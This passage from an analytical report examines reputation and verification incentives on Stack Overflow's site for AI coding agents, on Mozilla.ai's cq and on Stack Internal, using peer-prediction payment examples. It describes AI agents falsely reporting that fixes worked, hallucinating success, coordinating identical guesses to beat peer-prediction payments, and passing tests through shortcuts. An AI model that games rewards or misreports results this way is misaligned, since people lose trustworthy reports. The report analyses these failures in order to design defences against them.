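Every agent on the site belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account. In Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, Stack Overflow's vice-president of product, Alex Lato, says the link is more or less permanent and that an agent's posts, votes and reports all affect its owner's reputation. This makes it harder for an owner to abandon an agent that has misbehaved and start again with a clean record.

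How much it deters people depends on what they have to lose, and Lato also says a new account is quick to create. In the announcement's sample profile, the owner is the company's chief executive, whose reputation of 101 is too low to cast a downvote on Stack Overflow. The announcement doesn't explain whether points that an agent earns can unlock powers for its owner on the main site. If they can, somebody could gain the right to edit or close other people's posts by running agents that earn enough points.

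Owners are also supposed to review drafts. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires review and approval, but the announcement describes only an instruction for the agent to show its owner the draft. Unless the site enforces that step, an owner tired of being asked could presumably tell the agent to skip it. Lato says posts are also moderated before they appear.

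Even an owner willing to check posts may catch few errors. Lato runs about a dozen agents on the site. If each drafted five posts a day, spending two minutes on each post would take two hours a day. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study spent about that long on each answer and still missed many of the wrong ones. An owner who watched the agent fix the bug would probably do better, because they could see the result.

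The people with the most reputation to stake are not keen on the project. When goncalovelosa looked, the announcement on Stack Overflow's discussion site had a score of −48, and all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, a user asked how the company would make money from the service. Others complained that the posts lacked the open licence that covers ordinary Stack Overflow answers, and that the company's terms of service banned AI agents. If experienced users stay away, the site will have to rely on owners whose reputations give readers less information.

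### Reports as the next target

If a site rewards reports instead of posts, and each report earns points whatever its content, an agent can earn the most by sending as many as possible, just as the contributor in the earlier example did by writing quick answers. An agent might need ten minutes to test a fix properly, but it can report "worked as written" in a second without testing anything. Someone with a dozen agents could have all of them confirm the same post, unless the site counts their reports as one.

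An agent's reports can be wrong even when it isn't cheating, because it can mistake a failed fix for a successful one. goncalovelosa writes, "Agents can hallucinate success". Chishti and colleagues add that agents can learn to do well on an evaluation procedure itself. If developers reward an agent for reporting success, it may report success more readily.

Suppose half of all posted fixes work. Agents report success for 95% of the fixes that work and 20% of those that don't. One report of success then raises the chance that a fix works from 50% to 83%, and three independent reports raise it to 99%. But if the agents run the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 83% no matter how many of them report success.

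In practice, agents' errors will be partly correlated. Two copies of a model may work on different computers with different software versions, and each may get useful information from the other's results. They are most likely to share an error when they have to judge success for themselves, for example when a program runs without an error message but gives a subtly wrong result. The announcement gives no figure for how often agents' reports are wrong, so outsiders can't tell how much to trust the reports.

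### cq and Stack Internal

Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, launched a similar project called cq. It came out on 23 March 2026, according to rentierdigital (2026), eleven weeks before Stack Overflow's. *cq* (2026) explains that agents starting unfamiliar work first look up what others have learned. They also propose new knowledge, confirm what works and flag what is out of date. A piece of knowledge earns trust "through use, not authority", and its confidence score rises as more agents confirm it.

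The early version is open source and includes a screen for reviewing entries. Knowledge can stay on one computer, be shared within an organisation or go into a global collection. People in an organisation have good reason to keep its collection accurate because they use it themselves. They may also gain little from inflating a score if it brings them no public reputation. The global collection will lack some of that protection, and Mozilla.ai is still deciding how reputation should work there.

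One of Mozilla.ai's own examples shows how easily an agent could confirm the wrong thing. An agent might learn that Stripe, a payments service, responds to some rejected requests with the code 200, which normally means success, and puts the error message in the text of the response. An agent that checked only the code would report that its request had worked, and so would every other agent with the same habit.

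Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's product for workplaces, combines several signals into one score. The first parts of a new version arrived in July 2026. Stack Overflow's *Your trusted knowledge layer* (2026) describes labels that show how much confidence to place in each chat answer and cards that show where the information came from. The company had added scores for agents by October, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026). Each score reflects a piece of knowledge's source, its age, the expertise behind it, whether other sources agree and whether a person has confirmed it. An agent can use the score to decide whether to check further or ask for help. If it asks for help, the system finds a suitable expert and messages them through Slack or Microsoft Teams.

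Ashish Chaturvedi, an analyst at HFS Research, says that agents have usually treated all of a company's documents as equally reliable, and he predicts that the scores will reduce supervision and rework. Stephanie Walter of HyperFrame Research was more cautious. She pointed out that Slack threads and AI conversations can contain guesses and errors, and that companies have to decide who will validate them and when they expire.

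Employees are easier to hold responsible than strangers with new accounts, and a named expert who knows the system can settle many questions quickly. But the parts of the score can mislead. A trivial edit might make an old page look fresh. If someone copies a mistaken Slack message into a document and an AI system then summarises both, one error may look like three sources that agree.

### Paying for honest reports

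Economists have tried to design payments that make honesty worthwhile even when nobody can check the truth. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed one such method, peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict another person's honest report on the same thing.

A simple bonus for agreement isn't enough to ensure honest reports. Suppose 80% of posted fixes are sound. A sound fix works for 90% of the agents that try it, and an unsound one works for 30%. An agent whose attempt failed should doubt the fix more, but the next agent still has a 52% chance of success. If the site rewarded matching reports, the first agent would do slightly better by falsely reporting success.

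Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast. An agent whose attempt worked should expect another to succeed with probability 85%, so the site reads "worked" as a forecast of 0.85 and "did not work" as a forecast of 0.52. It then pays

10 × (1 − (x − forecast)²)

where x is 1 if the other agent reports success and 0 if it reports failure. This gives the following payments:

| First agent's report | Other agent reports success | Other agent reports failure |
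|---|---|---|
| Worked | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Did not work | 7.7 | 7.3 |

An agent does best by telling the truth, as long as it expects the other agent to be honest. After a failed attempt, an honest report earns 7.5 on average and a false one 6.4. After a successful attempt, an honest report earns 8.8 and a false one 7.6.

That condition is a serious weakness. If every agent reports "worked" without testing anything, each earns 9.8, while honest agents average only 8.5 and have to run the tests. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a method that addresses this problem in 2013. In a simple version, two agents gain a point if they agree about the same post and lose a point if their reports on two unrelated posts agree. Agents that always report "worked" agree in both comparisons, so the gain and loss cancel. Honest agents agree about the same post 77% of the time and about unrelated posts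 66% of the time, so they earn 0.12 points on average.

Agents that share a model can defeat this version too. Suppose they read each post and guess whether the fix would work, without trying it. They guess "worked" for 78% of posts, the same share as in honest testing. Two copies of the model always make the same guess about the same post, and their guesses about unrelated posts match 66% of the time. This earns them 0.34 points, about three times what honest testing earns. Even if their guesses about the same post matched only 90% of the time, they would earn 0.24.

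The payments reward whatever two agents have in common, so a shared mistake earns as much as a shared observation. People share prejudices too, but thousands of agents may be running exactly the same model. Comparing agents with different models and owners would help, although models from different companies can still share errors because they learn from many of the same web pages.

A site can also check some of the reports itself. If a false report earns 1 point when nobody notices, and the site audits 5% of reports, it must deduct more than 19 points for each false report it catches so that lying loses points on average. A deduction that large would be harsh on an agent that made an honest mistake, and it wouldn't deter an owner who has no points to lose. Audits that a computer can do alone take the least effort.

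### Running the code

For some questions, a site can test a fix itself instead of asking anyone whether it worked. The asker could supply a small program that reproduces the fault, the software versions involved and a test that currently fails. The site would then run each proposed answer in an isolated environment and show whether it passed. Agents couldn't change the result by lying or by agreeing with each other.

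Somebody still has to write the test. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) compares this effort with the repeated work of reviewing an agent's output by hand. A test takes over part of the job of the "oracle", the person who decides whether a result is right, and it applies the same condition every time. A test that takes 15 minutes to write and replaces a two-minute check saves time overall by the eighth use. Tests are therefore more useful for common problems than for rare questions, which may get only one or two answers.

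The random-number question from the start of the report would suit a test well, since a program can generate ten numbers and check that they aren't all the same. But an answerer could pass by adding a short pause before creating each generator, so that each one starts from a different clock reading. This would make the program needlessly slow. A better answer would create one generator and reuse it. If the site rewarded passing tests, passing would itself become a target, so the test would also need a time limit.

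Other questions allow less complete tests, or none that settle the matter:

| Question | What a test can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How do I undo my last commit in Git? | Whether the command exists and restores the earlier version | Whether it also destroys work the asker wanted |
| Why does this page fail to load? | Whether it loads with the same software versions | Faults that appear only under heavy traffic |
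| Is this login code secure? | Whether it resists known attacks | An attack that nobody thought to test |
| Which database should we choose? | Speed on a sample of the data | How hard it will be to maintain for five years |

Explanations are harder to test than code. Most of the faulty ChatGPT answers in Kabir and colleagues' study had no code errors, so running the code would have missed many of the faults. A test written for the specific question would also catch some answers based on a misunderstanding of it, but it would miss a wrong explanation next to working code.

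Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests a compromise for claims that a computer can't fully check. An agent makes a judgement and saves an evidence file with its inputs and reasons. An automated check confirms that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input changes later, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. Other agents can reread the reasons and look for mistakes, which should become easier as models improve.

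Agents on Stack Overflow's site could attach similar details to their reports, such as the software version, the command they ran and its output. Old reports would then be due for another test whenever a new version came out. Agents could still forge the output unless the site reran the command, and Matsakis warns that they tend to take shortcuts. Nobody can automatically check the reasons agents give.

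The site would also have to decide how many points each kind of check earns. Chishti and colleagues point out that verification ranges from light automated checks to costly expert review. If both earn the same points, agents and their owners have a strong incentive to choose the light checks, so expert review will come last to the questions that most need it.
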